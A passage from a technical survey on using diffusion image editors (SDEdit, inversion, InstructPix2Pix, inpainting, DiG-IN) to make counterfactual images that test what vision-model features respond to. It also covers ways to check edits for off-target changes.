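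Human annotators then chose which of the two captions matched each image. They chose correctly for 79% of the images generated from original captions, but only 67% of those from altered captions. Le and colleagues suspect that the shared attention maps sometimes kept the altered image from showing what its caption described. The annotators judged only the match with the caption, so these figures don't measure how well the model preserved the rest of the scene.

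Choosing the pairs with CLIP could also bias a test of CLIP's own features, because it favours edits that CLIP responds to in the expected way. Someone studying those features would do better to choose the pairs with a different model.

### Adding noise to a real photograph

Generated pairs are less useful for finding out why a feature responds to one of its top-activating photographs. That requires editing the photograph itself, and the simplest method is to run only the last part of the diffusion process. Meng and colleagues call this SDEdit. To remove the web from the spider photograph, a researcher would:

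1. add noise to the photograph up to some step, such as 500 out of 1,000;
2. write a prompt for the desired result, such as "a spider in front of green leaves";
3. let the model remove the noise from step 500 onwards, following the prompt.

The model uses whatever remains visible through the noise to preserve the scene. The noise has to hide the web, or the model will draw it again.

A rough calculation shows why it is hard to choose how much noise to add. Suppose a thread of the web is 0.4 brighter than the leaves behind it, on a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, and that the model works directly on pixels. At step 100 the difference is still 0.38, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. A line of such pixels stands out, so the web will probably survive. At step 500 the difference is only 0.11 and the standard deviation is 0.96, so the thread has almost disappeared.

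The spider's body is easier to see through noise because it covers many neighbouring pixels, over which the noise averages out. If the body is 0.8 darker than the leaves and covers 3,600 pixels, then at step 500 the average difference is 0.22 and the noise in that average is only about 0.02. But the spider's legs are nearly as thin as the threads, so enough noise to hide the web will also hide much of the legs. The edited photograph is likely to show a spider of the right size in the right place, but with new legs. The veins of the leaves will also be new. Any of these changes could affect the activation of a feature that responds to thin radiating lines.

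Meng and colleagues measured this trade-off on paintings made of coloured strokes, which their model turned into realistic pictures. Adding more noise made the results more realistic but less faithful to the painting. Starting between 30% and 60% of the way to pure noise worked well for most paintings, and they used the same setting for all the images in a task. This range is only a first guess for removing objects from photographs. Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025) reported in *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* that adding noise to an image and then removing it with a new prompt often changed its structure considerably.

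### Recovering the noise behind a photograph

SDEdit adds random noise that is independent of the photograph. *Inversion* instead looks for noise from which the model would generate the photograph, which is the abduction step in Section 2. The model then generates a new image from that noise with a different prompt.

One approach uses DDIM, a way of running a diffusion model without fresh noise. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) give the formula for a step, which in the notation above is

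x_{t−1} = √ā_{t−1} · x̂₀ + √(1 − ā_{t−1}) · ε̂

At each step, the model estimates the clean image, then adds the predicted noise back at a slightly lower level. No step is random, so the starting noise and the prompt fully determine the result. A researcher can run the steps backwards from the photograph to find its starting noise, then forwards again with a prompt that doesn't mention the web.

However, each backward step is approximate, because it needs the noise prediction for an image that the calculation hasn't reached yet. Chiquier and colleagues note that these small errors can add up to a large deviation, particularly with guidance. The forward run could then change the spider photograph even with its original prompt. *Null-text inversion* corrects this by adjusting the blank prompt separately at each step until the forward run closely reproduces the photograph.

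Reconstructing an image accurately does not guarantee that an edit will change only what was intended. Augustin and colleagues used null-text inversion on photographs and then replaced the name of the main object in the prompt. This changed the image's overall structure, so they also copied the attention maps, as in Prompt-to-Prompt. The edits were often a good start but still changed more than necessary.

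Chiquier and colleagues instead used an *edit-friendly* inversion developed by Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues. It keeps the fresh noise in the process and works out what that noise would have to be. First, it adds separate random noise to the photograph for every step, which gives a series of noisy versions x₁, x₂ and so on. Let μ(x_t, c) be the model's prediction for the next, less noisy image, before it adds fresh noise. The fresh noise that leads from one version to the next is then

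z_t = (x_{t−1} − μ(x_t, c)) / σ_t

To edit the photograph, the model uses the same z_t with a new prompt c′. Writing x′ for the edited images and substituting the formula for z_t gives

x′_{t−1} = x_{t−1} + μ(x′_t, c′) − μ(x_t, c)

Each edited image is the noisy original plus the difference between two predictions. If the prompt stays the same, the difference is zero and the method returns the original photograph, apart from any loss from compression. If c is "a spider in a web" and c′ is "a spider in front of leaves", the predictions should be similar for the leaves and differ most around the threads. But they may also differ for the spider, because spiders in webs tend to hang with their legs spread, unlike spiders elsewhere. The method preserves the parts of the image where the two predictions agree, which aren't always the parts the researcher wants to preserve.

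The researcher can also skip some of the noisiest steps, which keeps the result closer to the original. As with SDEdit, if the researcher skips too many, the model can't change the image enough to make the edit.

Chiquier and colleagues wanted to show differences that people couldn't put into words, such as those between two kinds of simulated black hole, so they described each image to the model with a list of numbers from CLIP instead of text. To turn an image of one class into the other, they added the difference between the two classes' average lists to the image's list. But the averages also include whatever tends to accompany each class. For example, the difference between photographs with and without spiders would include webs, so this method would recreate the correlation between spiders and webs that the edit is supposed to break.

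### Editing by instruction

All of these methods require a description of the finished image. An instruction editor instead takes the photograph and a command such as "remove the spider web". Brooks and colleagues published an influential early example, InstructPix2Pix, in 2023. They trained it on pairs of images made with methods like Prompt-to-Prompt, and each pair came with an instruction that described the change.

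At every step, the network receives the noisy image, the instruction and the original photograph without noise. It has separate guidance strengths for the photograph, i, and the instruction, c:

ε̃ = ε̂(x_t) + s_I · [ε̂(x_t, i) − ε̂(x_t)] + s_T · [ε̂(x_t, i, c) − ε̂(x_t, i)]

The first bracket is the difference that the photograph makes, so raising s_I keeps the result closer to the photograph. The second is the further difference that the instruction makes, so raising s_T strengthens the edit. If the web is still there, the researcher can increase s_T. If the edit has also changed the spider, increasing s_I or reducing s_T may help.

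The model has access to the original photograph throughout, which is a clear advantage over SDEdit. But it still redraws the whole image, and nothing forces it to copy the parts that the instruction doesn't mention. Its training pairs were also imperfect, so it may have learned to make unrequested changes that often accompanied the requested ones.

In one test on pictures of cars, InstructPix2Pix was much better at adding a feature than at removing one. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) reports that when it was asked to switch brake lights on, a vision-language model judged them to be on 91% of the time, but when it was asked to switch them off, it succeeded only 14% of the time. A newer editor, FLUX, switched them on 95% of the time and off 72% of the time. General-purpose editors also altered the car's body or the surrounding scene. In *LINE*, failures like these made it hard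 to tell whether a label was wrong or an edit was bad.

### Redrawing only part of the image

*Inpainting* restricts the edit to a chosen area, called a mask. Let m be 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it. In a simple version, the model combines two noisy images at each step:

x_t = m · (image being drawn) + (1 − m) · (photograph with noise up to step t)

Everything outside the mask comes from the photograph. After the last step, the researcher can paste the original pixels back into that area so that it is exactly the same in both versions. Meng and colleagues mention a masked variant of SDEdit for cases where part of an image must stay identical.

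Using a mask ensures that the image outside it stays the same, which no prompt can ensure. To remove the spider and keep the web, a researcher would mask the spider, and the model would have to continue the threads across the gap. It can use the surrounding web as a guide, though it may get the pattern slightly wrong. Removing the web is harder because the threads extend over most of the picture, so a mask that covers them protects little of the scene. The researcher also has to leave the spider out of the mask while covering the narrow spaces between its legs. Any thread outside the mask will remain, and so will the web's shadow on a leaf if the mask doesn't cover it.

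Even a perfect mask doesn't determine what should replace the web. Without the web, a spider that was hanging from it has no support. If the generative model puts a twig under the spider, the edit adds a twig as well as removing the web. If it doesn't add any support, the vision model is given an image of a floating spider, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

### The editors in use in 2026

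Recent work mostly uses large, general-purpose editors that follow written instructions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) used FireRed-Image-Edit to test SAE latents in a driving model. They first used an object detector and a VLM to generate an instruction suited to each scene, so that, for example, pedestrians appeared only where there was a crosswalk. In *EDCT-Bench*, Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) used Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 Max and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image to test whether VLMs explain their answers truthfully. *SparseWAM* (2026) used the small FLUX.2-klein-4B to edit driving scenes, and two annotators rejected only 1.82% of the initial edits. *TrafficImag* (2026), a test of edited traffic scenes, includes Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro and OpenAI's GPT Image 2.

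Xiaohongshu's report explains how one of these editors works. FireRed-Image-Edit builds on Alibaba's open Qwen-Image and differs from InstructPix2Pix in several ways:

- *How it uses the photograph.* InstructPix2Pix stacks the photograph on top of the noisy image as extra input channels. FireRed-Image-Edit divides both into patches and processes them together with the text in one long sequence. Each patch can draw on any other, and matching patches in the two images have the same position labels, which makes it easier to copy what shouldn't change.
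- *How it interprets the instruction.* A VLM processes the instruction together with the photograph, so the phrase "the web on the left" can refer to something in the picture. InstructPix2Pix uses a simpler text encoder that doesn't see the photograph.
- *How it removes noise.* It uses *rectified flow*, a close relative of the diffusion procedure above. The noisy image is (1 − σ) · x₀ + σ · ε, and the network predicts the difference between the noise and the image, v = ε − x₀. Subtracting σ · v from the noisy image then gives an estimate of the clean one.
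- *What it learned from.* Xiaohongshu collected 700 million editing pairs and 900 million images with captions, then kept a little over 100 million examples in total, split evenly between the two kinds. Some pairs came from video, and some from 3D graphics, where software can change one thing and leave every other pixel alone. The company also swapped the "before" and "after" images in some pairs, which turns an example of adding an object into an example of removing it.

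After this training, Xiaohongshu used reinforcement learning to reward edits that a vision-language model judged good. It also penalised changes to people's faces, because ordinary training did not preserve identity well enough. It did not add a similar penalty for changes to spiders or webs.

Less is known about how the commercial editors work, and Xiaohongshu calls them black boxes. Researchers who use one over the internet usually can't fix the starting noise or copy attention maps, so they have to rely on the wording of the instruction.

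Xiaohongshu compared the editors on ImgEdit, a public benchmark that scores edits out of 5 for following the instruction and for visual quality. It also used its own benchmark, REDEdit-Bench, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The last column gives the scores for English instructions.

| Editor | ImgEdit: adding | ImgEdit: removing | ImgEdit: overall | REDEdit-Bench: removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
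| InstructPix2Pix | 2.45 | 1.50 | 1.88 | not reported |
| FLUX.2 Dev | 4.50 | 4.65 | 4.35 | 4.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 4.44 | 4.63 | 4.37 | 4.52 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 4.54 | 4.46 | 4.51 | 4.42 |
| FireRed-Image-Edit | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.56 | 4.46 |

Editors have improved a lot since InstructPix2Pix, especially at removing things, but the differences among the newer ones are much less reliable. Xiaohongshu made the comparison, and its own product came first on ImgEdit, while Gemini 3 Pro Image had the highest overall score on REDEdit-Bench. FLUX.2 Dev was the best of the five at removing things on one benchmark and the worst of the four tested on the other. Attractiveness also raises an image's score, but an attractive image can differ from the original in ways that change a feature's response.

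Ding and colleagues ran the same test with two editors, using only edits that passed an automatic check. They scored Gemini 2.5 Flash on how consistently its answers and explanations followed the changes in the images. With one language model as the judge, the score was 0.61 for edits by Gemini 3 Pro Image and 0.60 for edits by FLUX.2 Max; with another judge, the scores were 0.53 and 0.54, respectively. The choice of editor mattered less than the choice of judge. This is reassuring for questions that a VLM answers in words, but a feature's activation can respond to a small shift in colour or texture that would leave such an answer unchanged.

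## How can one check that an edit changed only what was intended?

Suppose an editor erases the spider from a photograph of a spider in its web, and a feature's activation falls from 0.90 to 0.50. This supports the description "spider" only if removing the spider caused the drop. The editor may also have made *off-target changes*, meaning changes to anything besides the property the researcher wanted to alter. Different editing errors lead to different mistakes about what the feature responds to.

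| Fault | Example | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The edit did not happen | A blurred spider is still there | A spider feature seems not to respond to spiders |
| Something unrelated changed | The leaves are sharper and the light is warmer | A feature for leaf veins seems to respond to spiders |
| A usual companion changed too | The web vanished with the spider | A web feature seems to respond to spiders |
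| The editor left traces | There is a smooth patch where the spider was | Spiders seem to suppress a feature that responds to smooth surfaces |
| The result is unlike the model's training images | After the web is erased, the spider floats in mid-air | The activation reflects the strangeness of the scene, not the missing web |

Edits commonly cause unrelated changes. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* that editing methods without a mask altered details around an object when they changed its colour. Pushing a method to succeed on every edit can make these problems worse. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), a baseline method that edited faces to smile gave some of them glowing teeth. As that method approached a perfect success rate, its images moved much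 further from real ones on a standard measure.

### Companions that the generator has learned

The most troublesome unintended change is adding or removing an object that usually appears with the one being edited, because it is then unclear which of the two the feature responds to, and editing is supposed to settle that. For example, spiders and webs usually appear together in the photographs that generative models learn from, so a model asked to remove a spider may also remove its web.

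In Section 2's invented example, the web feature had an activation of 0.90 with a web and a spider, 0.85 with only a web and 0.05 with neither. Erasing the spider should therefore change the activation by −0.05. If the editor also erases the web in 30% of the photographs, the average difference becomes

0.7 × (−0.05) + 0.3 × (−0.85) = −0.29

This is almost six times the true effect. Checking that the spider is gone would not reveal the problem, because it is gone from every picture.

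In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) used InstructPix2Pix to change the apparent sex of faces. They found that the editor tended to remove makeup, which most of the women in their photographs seemed to be wearing, when making a face look male. A feature that responds to lipstick would then seem to respond to female faces.

The same study shows why it helps to edit attributes separately when they often occur together. Hair length often goes with sex, but facial traits such as a beard don't cause it, so the team edited hair length separately. A blond-hair classifier changed its output on 10% of the pairs that differed in sex and 15% of those that differed in hair length. After the team trained a classifier to treat both images in a sex pair alike, these figures became 3% and 20%. If each edit had changed both attributes, the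 team couldn't have seen that the influence of sex shrank while that of hair length grew.

Some unrequested changes are acceptable, however. Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, think that turning a picture of a bearded man into one of a woman should also remove the beard, because a person's sex affects whether they grow one. But someone who wants to know whether a feature responds to beards or to male faces needs a picture that changes one and keeps the other, even if the result looks less realistic. The researcher therefore has to decide before making the edit what should change.

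### Comparing pixels inside and outside a mask

One automatic check is to find out where the two images differ. Ding and colleagues built such a check for their test of whether VLMs explain their answers truthfully:

1. A language model reads the editing instruction and identifies the target object and the type of edit.
2. A detector finds the object. It searches the edited image if the edit added something, and the original image otherwise.
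3. A segmentation model traces the object's outline, and the program widens the outline slightly to make a mask.
4. The program aligns the edited image with the original, so that a slight shift of the whole picture doesn't count as a change everywhere.
5. It marks a pixel as changed if the colour and edges there differ enough, or if the local structure does.
6. It accepts the edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the mask and fewer than 30% of those outside it have changed.

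Ding and colleagues retried each failed edit once, which fixed about 20% of them, and left the rest out of the scores.

The study used 300 pairs of images and questions, with 160 about everyday scenes, 80 about driving and 60 about positions in space. A vision-language model (VLM) first answered each question and explained its answer. A language model then picked up to two visual details from the explanation, and an image editor changed them one after the other. For example, a VLM recognized a racket by its strings, so the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface. The VLM answered the question again and still cited the strings.

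After each edit, the answer had to fit the new image, and the explanation couldn't rely on something that was no longer there. The answer didn't always have to change, since a car without headlights is still a car. A language model judged both the answer and the explanation, and a response scored 1 only if both passed.

| VLM | All | Everyday scenes | Driving | Positions in space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
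| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.22 |

Even the best model failed on about 40% of the edits. The models' answers generally fitted the edited images better than the models' explanations did. Small differences between models' scores mean little, because five runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.04.

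A low score could also result from bad edits, since a VLM is right to mention strings that the editor failed to remove. To check for this, two people judged 128 of the edits. The automatic check agreed with one of them on 90% of the edits and with the other on 95%, while the two people agreed with each other on 87%. This agreement is high, but a check that accepted every edit would also have agreed with people most of the time if most of the edits were valid. Both people could score the VLM's response for 100 of the edits, and they gave the same score on 88% of these. The automatic scores matched theirs about as often.

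### What a pixel mask cannot detect

A limit of 30% allows large off-target changes, including the loss of the spider's web, the companion that matters most here. Suppose an image has a million pixels, of which the spider's mask covers 50,000 and the threads of the web another 40,000. If the editor erases the web along with the spider, only about 4% of the pixels outside the mask change. Even if comparing small neighbourhoods quadrupled the altered area, the figure would be 17%, and the edit would still pass.

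The check also doesn't show whether the change inside the mask is the right one. An edit that replaced the spider with a beetle or a brown smear would pass. A faint colour change across the whole picture may stay below the threshold at every pixel outside the mask and still affect a feature. The check also misses small shifts, because the alignment step corrects them before the comparison, but the vision model receives the shifted image.

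These limits matter less for Ding and colleagues, who wanted to know whether a VLM's text matched the image. Someone measuring an activation could use a stricter threshold, but it would also reject good edits that remove an object along with its shadow outside the mask.

A more direct check is to copy the original pixels back everywhere outside the mask and measure the activation again. If the activation stays at 0.50, the changes outside the mask didn't cause the fall. If it rises to 0.85, they caused most of it. Pasting may leave a visible seam, so the researcher should also look at the result.

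### Having people or a VLM inspect the pairs

People can notice that a web is missing or that a spider has turned into a beetle. Jung and colleagues used human reviewers to build two sets of face pairs. They edited 720 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and 632 from LFW, another collection. Five people then marked each pair as correct or incorrect, using guidelines based on makeup and nine traits related to sex, such as facial hair and jawline. The team kept the pairs that at least three reviewers marked as correct.

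Only 230 of the CelebA pairs (32%) and 144 of the LFW pairs (23%) remained. Five other people then checked these pairs. By majority vote, the apparent sex had changed correctly in 96.5% of the CelebA pairs and 98.6% of the LFW pairs. Three other properties (blond hair, grey hair and smiling) had stayed the same in an average of 96.0% of the CelebA pairs and 93.8% of the LFW pairs.

The second check is reassuring about those three properties but not about others. The team had amended the guidelines so that annotators wouldn't reject a pair just because the makeup had changed. This was reasonable for a fairness study, which would otherwise have lost even more pairs, but it means the data still contain a change known to accompany the intended one. Someone studying a feature that might respond to makeup would have to filter the pairs again.

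Strict filtering also changes which photographs the result applies to. Editing models probably do better with a large spider on a plain background than with a small one among twigs, so the pairs that pass the filter may be mostly easy cases. A researcher can check for this by comparing the feature's activation on original photographs whose edits passed with its activation on those whose edits failed.

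A vision-language model (VLM) can inspect far more pairs of original and edited images than people can. In *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*, Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026) built training data for VLMs by having a VLM plan a small edit that would change the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-3.0 then made the edit.

Sun and colleagues report that the editing succeeded for 4,396 of 5,079 images, or 86.6%. They don't define success at this stage, so the figure may mean little more than that the editor returned a usable picture. A VLM then compared each edited image with the original, and only 2,959 pairs passed, or 58.3% of the original 5,079. The 58.3% figure is a better guide to how often the edits worked.

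Even this check was looser than described. According to the paper, the VLM accepted a pair only if the correct answer had changed and the rest of the scene had not. But Sun and colleagues' printed prompt contains neither the question nor the answers. With this prompt, the VLM scores from 0 to 1 how faithfully the new image follows the instruction, and a score of 0.75 allows "minor imperfections". Checking edits for a study of a feature requires a more specific prompt, for example one with separate questions about the spider, the web, the leaves and the light. Stricter checking needn't cost much, since all the edits together cost about 643 yuan, or 0.15 yuan per edited image.

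*Causally Steered Diffusion for Automated Video Counterfactual Generation* (2025) uses a less direct comparison. A VLM describes each of the two images in detail, leaving out the properties that are allowed to change, and a language model measures how similar the descriptions are. This could reveal a missing web even if nobody thought to ask about webs. It would not reveal a change that the descriptions omit, such as a slightly different texture.

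### Measures for counterfactual images

*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* proposes three tests, derived from Pearl's theory of counterfactuals, for models that make counterfactual images. Let F(x, c, c*) be the image the model produces when it changes the properties of image x from c to c*.

- *Composition* is the distance between x and F(x, c, c). The model makes no change, so it should return the original image.
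- *Reversibility* is the distance between x and F(F(x, c, c*), c*, c). The model makes a change and then undoes it, which should also return the original.
- *Effectiveness* is how well the properties that a separate classifier finds in F(x, c, c*) match c*.

None of these checks is enough by itself. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a useless model that always returns the original image gets perfect scores for composition and reversibility.

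Melistas and colleagues kept composition and effectiveness but dropped reversibility, because some changes can't be undone exactly. They added *realism*, which measures how close the edited images, as a set, are to real ones, and *minimality*, which measures whether an edit changed more than it had to. The minimality score compares images in a model's internal representation. An edited image should have moved away from its old class but still be closer to the original image than real images of the new class are.

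The study compared a simple variational autoencoder (VAE), a hierarchical VAE with several layers of hidden codes, and a GAN on handwritten digits, faces and brain scans. The table gives results for faces, where the models could change age, sex, beard and baldness.

| Measure | Simple VAE | Hierarchical VAE | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition, one pass (lower is better) | 0.282 | 0.122 | 0.276 |
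| Composition, ten passes (lower is better) | 0.412 | 0.240 | 0.490 |
| Effectiveness for beard edits (1 is perfect) | 0.296 | 0.441 | 0.233 |
| Minimality (lower is better) | 0.299 | 0.305 | 0.304 |
| Realism (lower is better) | 59.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |

The GAN made the most realistic faces but was the worst at changing beards, and after ten passes its faces were the furthest from the originals. The simple VAE scored best on minimality despite blurring the images, though the three minimality scores were almost the same. These models are older than current editors and worked on very small images, but the results are still a good reason to check several things and not to trust a pair just because it looks real.

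Melistas and colleagues acknowledge that measuring effectiveness requires assuming that their classifiers work properly. This weakness matters especially for testing features. A spider classifier trained on ordinary photographs might partly rely on webs, so it could classify an edited image as having no spider when the editor had removed only the web.

Composition is also harder to measure for diffusion models that use guidance, because guidance can alter an image even when the prompt describes the image as it already is. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) omits composition as ill-defined for these models. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) does apply all four of Melistas and colleagues' measures, including composition, to text-to-image diffusion models.

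*Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEAM-Bench, a newer benchmark that scores each unrelated property separately. It contains 316 pairs of descriptions that differ in one property, such as a colour, a material or an action. A model generates an image from one description and edits it to match the other. A vision-language model then evaluates whether the edit succeeded. It also outputs its confidence, before and after the edit, that each of the other properties is present. The preservation error is the average change in this confidence.

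The team's own editing method, which develops four versions of an image in parallel and favours the promising ones, succeeded on 97.8% of these edits with the diffusion model SDXL. The team used one VLM to choose among the versions and another to grade the results, which reduces the risk of counting an edit as successful only because the first VLM scored it highly.

However, on PIE-Bench, a collection of 700 existing images, the same method succeeded only 13.6% of the time. The team knew the starting noise of the images in SEAM-Bench, but on PIE-Bench it had to use SDEdit and added relatively little noise. The two benchmarks also contain different edits, so the results don't show how much each difference contributed to the drop. But a high success rate on generated images doesn't guarantee success on photographs.

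SEAM-Bench also has 192 edits that move towards or away from a stereotype, such as changing the sex of a bricklayer. SDXL alone succeeded on 76.7% of the edits away from stereotypes, and its success rates in the two directions differed by 4.3 percentage points. With the team's method, it succeeded on 90.0% of the edits away from stereotypes, and the difference fell to 1.4 points. A researcher could use the same comparison to see whether an editor is worse at separating spiders from webs than at putting them together.

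### Reconstruction without an edit

A person or a VLM checking each pair can miss subtle changes. Controls account for these by measuring how much the activation changes when the property under test stays the same. The simplest control is to pass the photograph through the generative model without asking for a change.

Yin and colleagues tested 13 models that label the parts of a picture. They measured the overlap between the predicted and correct regions, with 100 as a perfect score. The models averaged 84.4 on the original photographs, 83.2 on reconstructions, 80.5 after edits to an object's colour and 60.0 after edits to its material.

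They call the effect of reconstruction negligible compared with that of the edits. This is fair for the material edits, where reconstruction accounts for 1.2 of the 24.4 points lost, but for the colour edits it accounts for 1.2 of 4.0 points, or almost a third. The model X-Decoder scored 89.8 on the originals and 87.2 on both the reconstructions and the images with edited weather. Comparing the edited images only with the originals would suggest that the weather lowered the score, although reconstruction alone produces the same drop.

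The reconstruction should go through every step that the edited image does. Sun and colleagues' editor, for instance, always returned an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so a photograph of any other size or shape changed even if the edit was perfect.

### Sham edits

Reconstruction may underestimate unintended changes, because an editor can copy a picture more faithfully when it has nothing to change than when it must generate new content. A closer control is a *sham edit*, an edit of similar size that leaves the property under test unchanged, such as replacing a leaf about as large as the spider with another leaf. The random squares that Hesse and colleagues pasted into images, described in Section 2, had the same purpose.

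Suppose that erasing the spider lowers a feature's activation by 0.40, from 0.90 to 0.50, and that the sham edit lowers it by 0.15, from 0.90 to 0.75. Subtracting the effect of the sham edit gives

−0.40 − (−0.15) = −0.25

This estimate assumes that both edits do the same incidental damage, that this damage lowers the activation equally with and without the spider, and that the feature doesn't respond to the replaced leaf.

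Other assumptions lead to different estimates from the same measurements:

| Assumption about the damage | Estimated effect of losing the spider |
|---|---|
| It lowers the activation by 0.15 in both edits | −0.25 |
| It lowers the activation by the same proportion in both edits | −0.30 |
| It has no effect once the spider is gone | −0.40 |
| Erasing the spider does twice as much damage as the sham edit | −0.10 |

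In the second row, the sham edit leaves 0.75/0.90 = 83% of the activation. Without damage, the activation after the spider's removal would have been 0.50/0.83 = 0.60, which is 0.30 below the original.

More photographs would reduce the random error in these figures but wouldn't show which assumption is right. Different sham edits can help with that, such as masking the spider and having the model draw a similar one in the same place, which puts the synthetic pixels exactly where the real edit puts them. If this lowers the activation by about as much as replacing the leaf does, the exact location of the damage probably doesn't matter much. No sham edit of this kind controls for strangeness, though, because a new leaf leaves an ordinary scene, while erasing the web may leave a floating spider.

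### Reversed edits, other editors and other features

A researcher can also erase the spider and then ask the editor to put one back. The new spider won't have the same legs or markings, so it makes more sense to compare activations than pixels. If the activation goes from 0.90 to 0.50 and back to 0.88, the two edits probably did little lasting damage. If it returns only to 0.70, either the edits did lasting damage or the new spider differs in a way that affects the activation. Even a full return doesn't show that only the spider changed, because an editor that removes the web with the spider may also draw a new web when it puts the spider back.

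Using several editors helps to identify faults specific to one of them. If one editor leaves smooth patches and another leaves slightly grainy ones, a feature that reacts to only one kind of patch will give different results. But many editors learn from similar photographs, and some are built on the same model, as FireRed-Image-Edit is on Qwen-Image, so when asked to remove a spider, they may all remove its web too. It is better to include a method that works differently, such as inpainting with a careful mask or retouching a few photographs by hand.

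Sun and colleagues used another control for VLMs. For each pair of images, they asked one question whose answer the edit had changed and one unrelated to the edited region. Before special training, Qwen3.5-4B answered correctly for both images in 47.6% of pairs when the edit changed the answer and in 59.9% when the question was unrelated. The unrelated questions show whether a model responds selectively to the change, although a wrong answer can also mean that the question was hard.

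A researcher can check an edit by recording the activations of the vision model's other features along with the one under test. If erasing a spider also lowers the activation of features that respond to leaf texture, the edit has probably altered the leaves, even if nobody can see the difference. This check works only if the descriptions of those other features are right, so the researcher should start with features that earlier edits have tested thoroughly.

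## How can revealing edits be found without guessing the concept first?

For every edit so far, a person first guessed what a feature responded to, such as spiders or webs, then wrote an instruction or drew a mask and measured the activation difference. This method can only test ideas that someone already had. Suppose the feature responds to thin bright lines in front of a blurred background. Erasing the web lowers the activation, so "spider web" looks right, and nobody thinks to try a wire fence, which could also activate the feature.

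The feature's own activation can guide the edit. A program searches for a small change to the photograph that raises or lowers the activation as much as possible, and a person then looks at what changed.

### Why changing the pixels directly produces noise

The obvious search method uses the *gradient*, which gives the rate at which the activation changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter. The program computes the gradient, changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. The activation rises easily, but the picture usually looks the same or gains a faint, meaningless pattern. Researchers call such changes *adversarial*.

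Simple arithmetic shows why. For small changes δ to an image,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient for the i-th value in the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose each gradient has a size of 0.001, and the program changes each value by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, always in the helpful direction. Each change adds only 0.00001 to the activation, but together they add about 1.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically alter the activation by about 0.004. So the search doesn't need to draw a web when it can coordinate thousands of invisible changes instead.

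*Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* (2026) compares editing an image's pixels directly with editing a compressed version of the image, using 100 images of zebras and sorrel horses. The pixel edits changed the classifier's answer for 99% of the images, and the compressed edits changed it for 100%. The compressed edits produced more meaningful changes, while the pixel edits left artifacts with no visible meaning. Despite these artifacts, the pixel edits got the best score of all on a common measure of realism when a mask limited where the edits could go, presumably because a photograph of a horse still looks realistic with a little noise added.

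A generative model makes this shortcut much harder. The program changes the generator's inputs, such as its starting noise, instead of editing the pixels directly. Because the generator has learned to produce photographs, it can't produce most noise patterns, and the easiest remaining way to raise the activation of a web feature is to draw a web.

### StylEx, DiME and DVCE

StylEx (2021) used a GAN to find revealing edits without guessing the concept first. It needed a new GAN for each classifier, according to *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024). StylEx ranked the attributes the GAN could change by the average size of their effect on the classifier's output. It ignored whether the output rose or fell, so an attribute could rank highly even if its effects on different images cancelled out. A person then had to look at each attribute and name it.

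In 2022, DiME and DVCE applied the idea to diffusion models. Both use the classifier's gradient to push the image towards a chosen class at each denoising step. In a comparison in *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), DiME changed the classifier's answer for 97% of face images but for none of the images in three harder tasks, such as turning horses into zebras. DVCE succeeded on 58% to 99% of the images in those tasks, but it was hard to apply to a new model because it needed a diffusion model trained on the same dataset and a second classifier trained to resist adversarial noise.

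### Steering a diffusion model with one neuron

DiG-IN, the method that Augustin and colleagues introduced, needs neither. It uses an ordinary text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion, and works with any vision model for which a program can compute gradients. For a single neuron, it looks for

max f(G(x_T, c₁…c_T, ∅₁…∅_T))

Here f is the neuron's activation and G is the whole process that turns noise into a finished image. The search can change the starting noise x_T and, at each step, the encoded prompt c_t and the encoded blank prompt ∅_t. DiG-IN runs the diffusion model without adding fresh noise (Section 3), so these inputs fully determine the image. The program can then trace the gradient from the neuron back through the finished image and every denoising step to the inputs.

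DiG-IN's prompts are lists of numbers, and the search can move them to values that no sentence would produce. As a result, it can find an edit that nobody has put into words, but the edit doesn't come with a description.

The diffusion model doesn't rule out adversarial changes completely, so Augustin and colleagues also computed the gradient for 16 random crops of the picture, with a little noise added to each, and averaged the results. This favors changes that still work after cropping, such as a real web, over patterns that work only at exact pixel positions.

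### Pictures that a neuron responds to strongly

The first use of DiG-IN is to make new pictures that activate a neuron. A VLM lists the objects in the neuron's five top-activating images, and Stable Diffusion draws eight pictures of each object. The search then starts from the prompt whose pictures activate the neuron most. The table shows two pictures of each kind for three neurons in an image classifier.

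| Neuron | Starting word | Top training images | Pictures from the word alone | Pictures after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 494 | water | 7.95, 7.24 | 0.02, 2.12 | 17.61, 16.42 |
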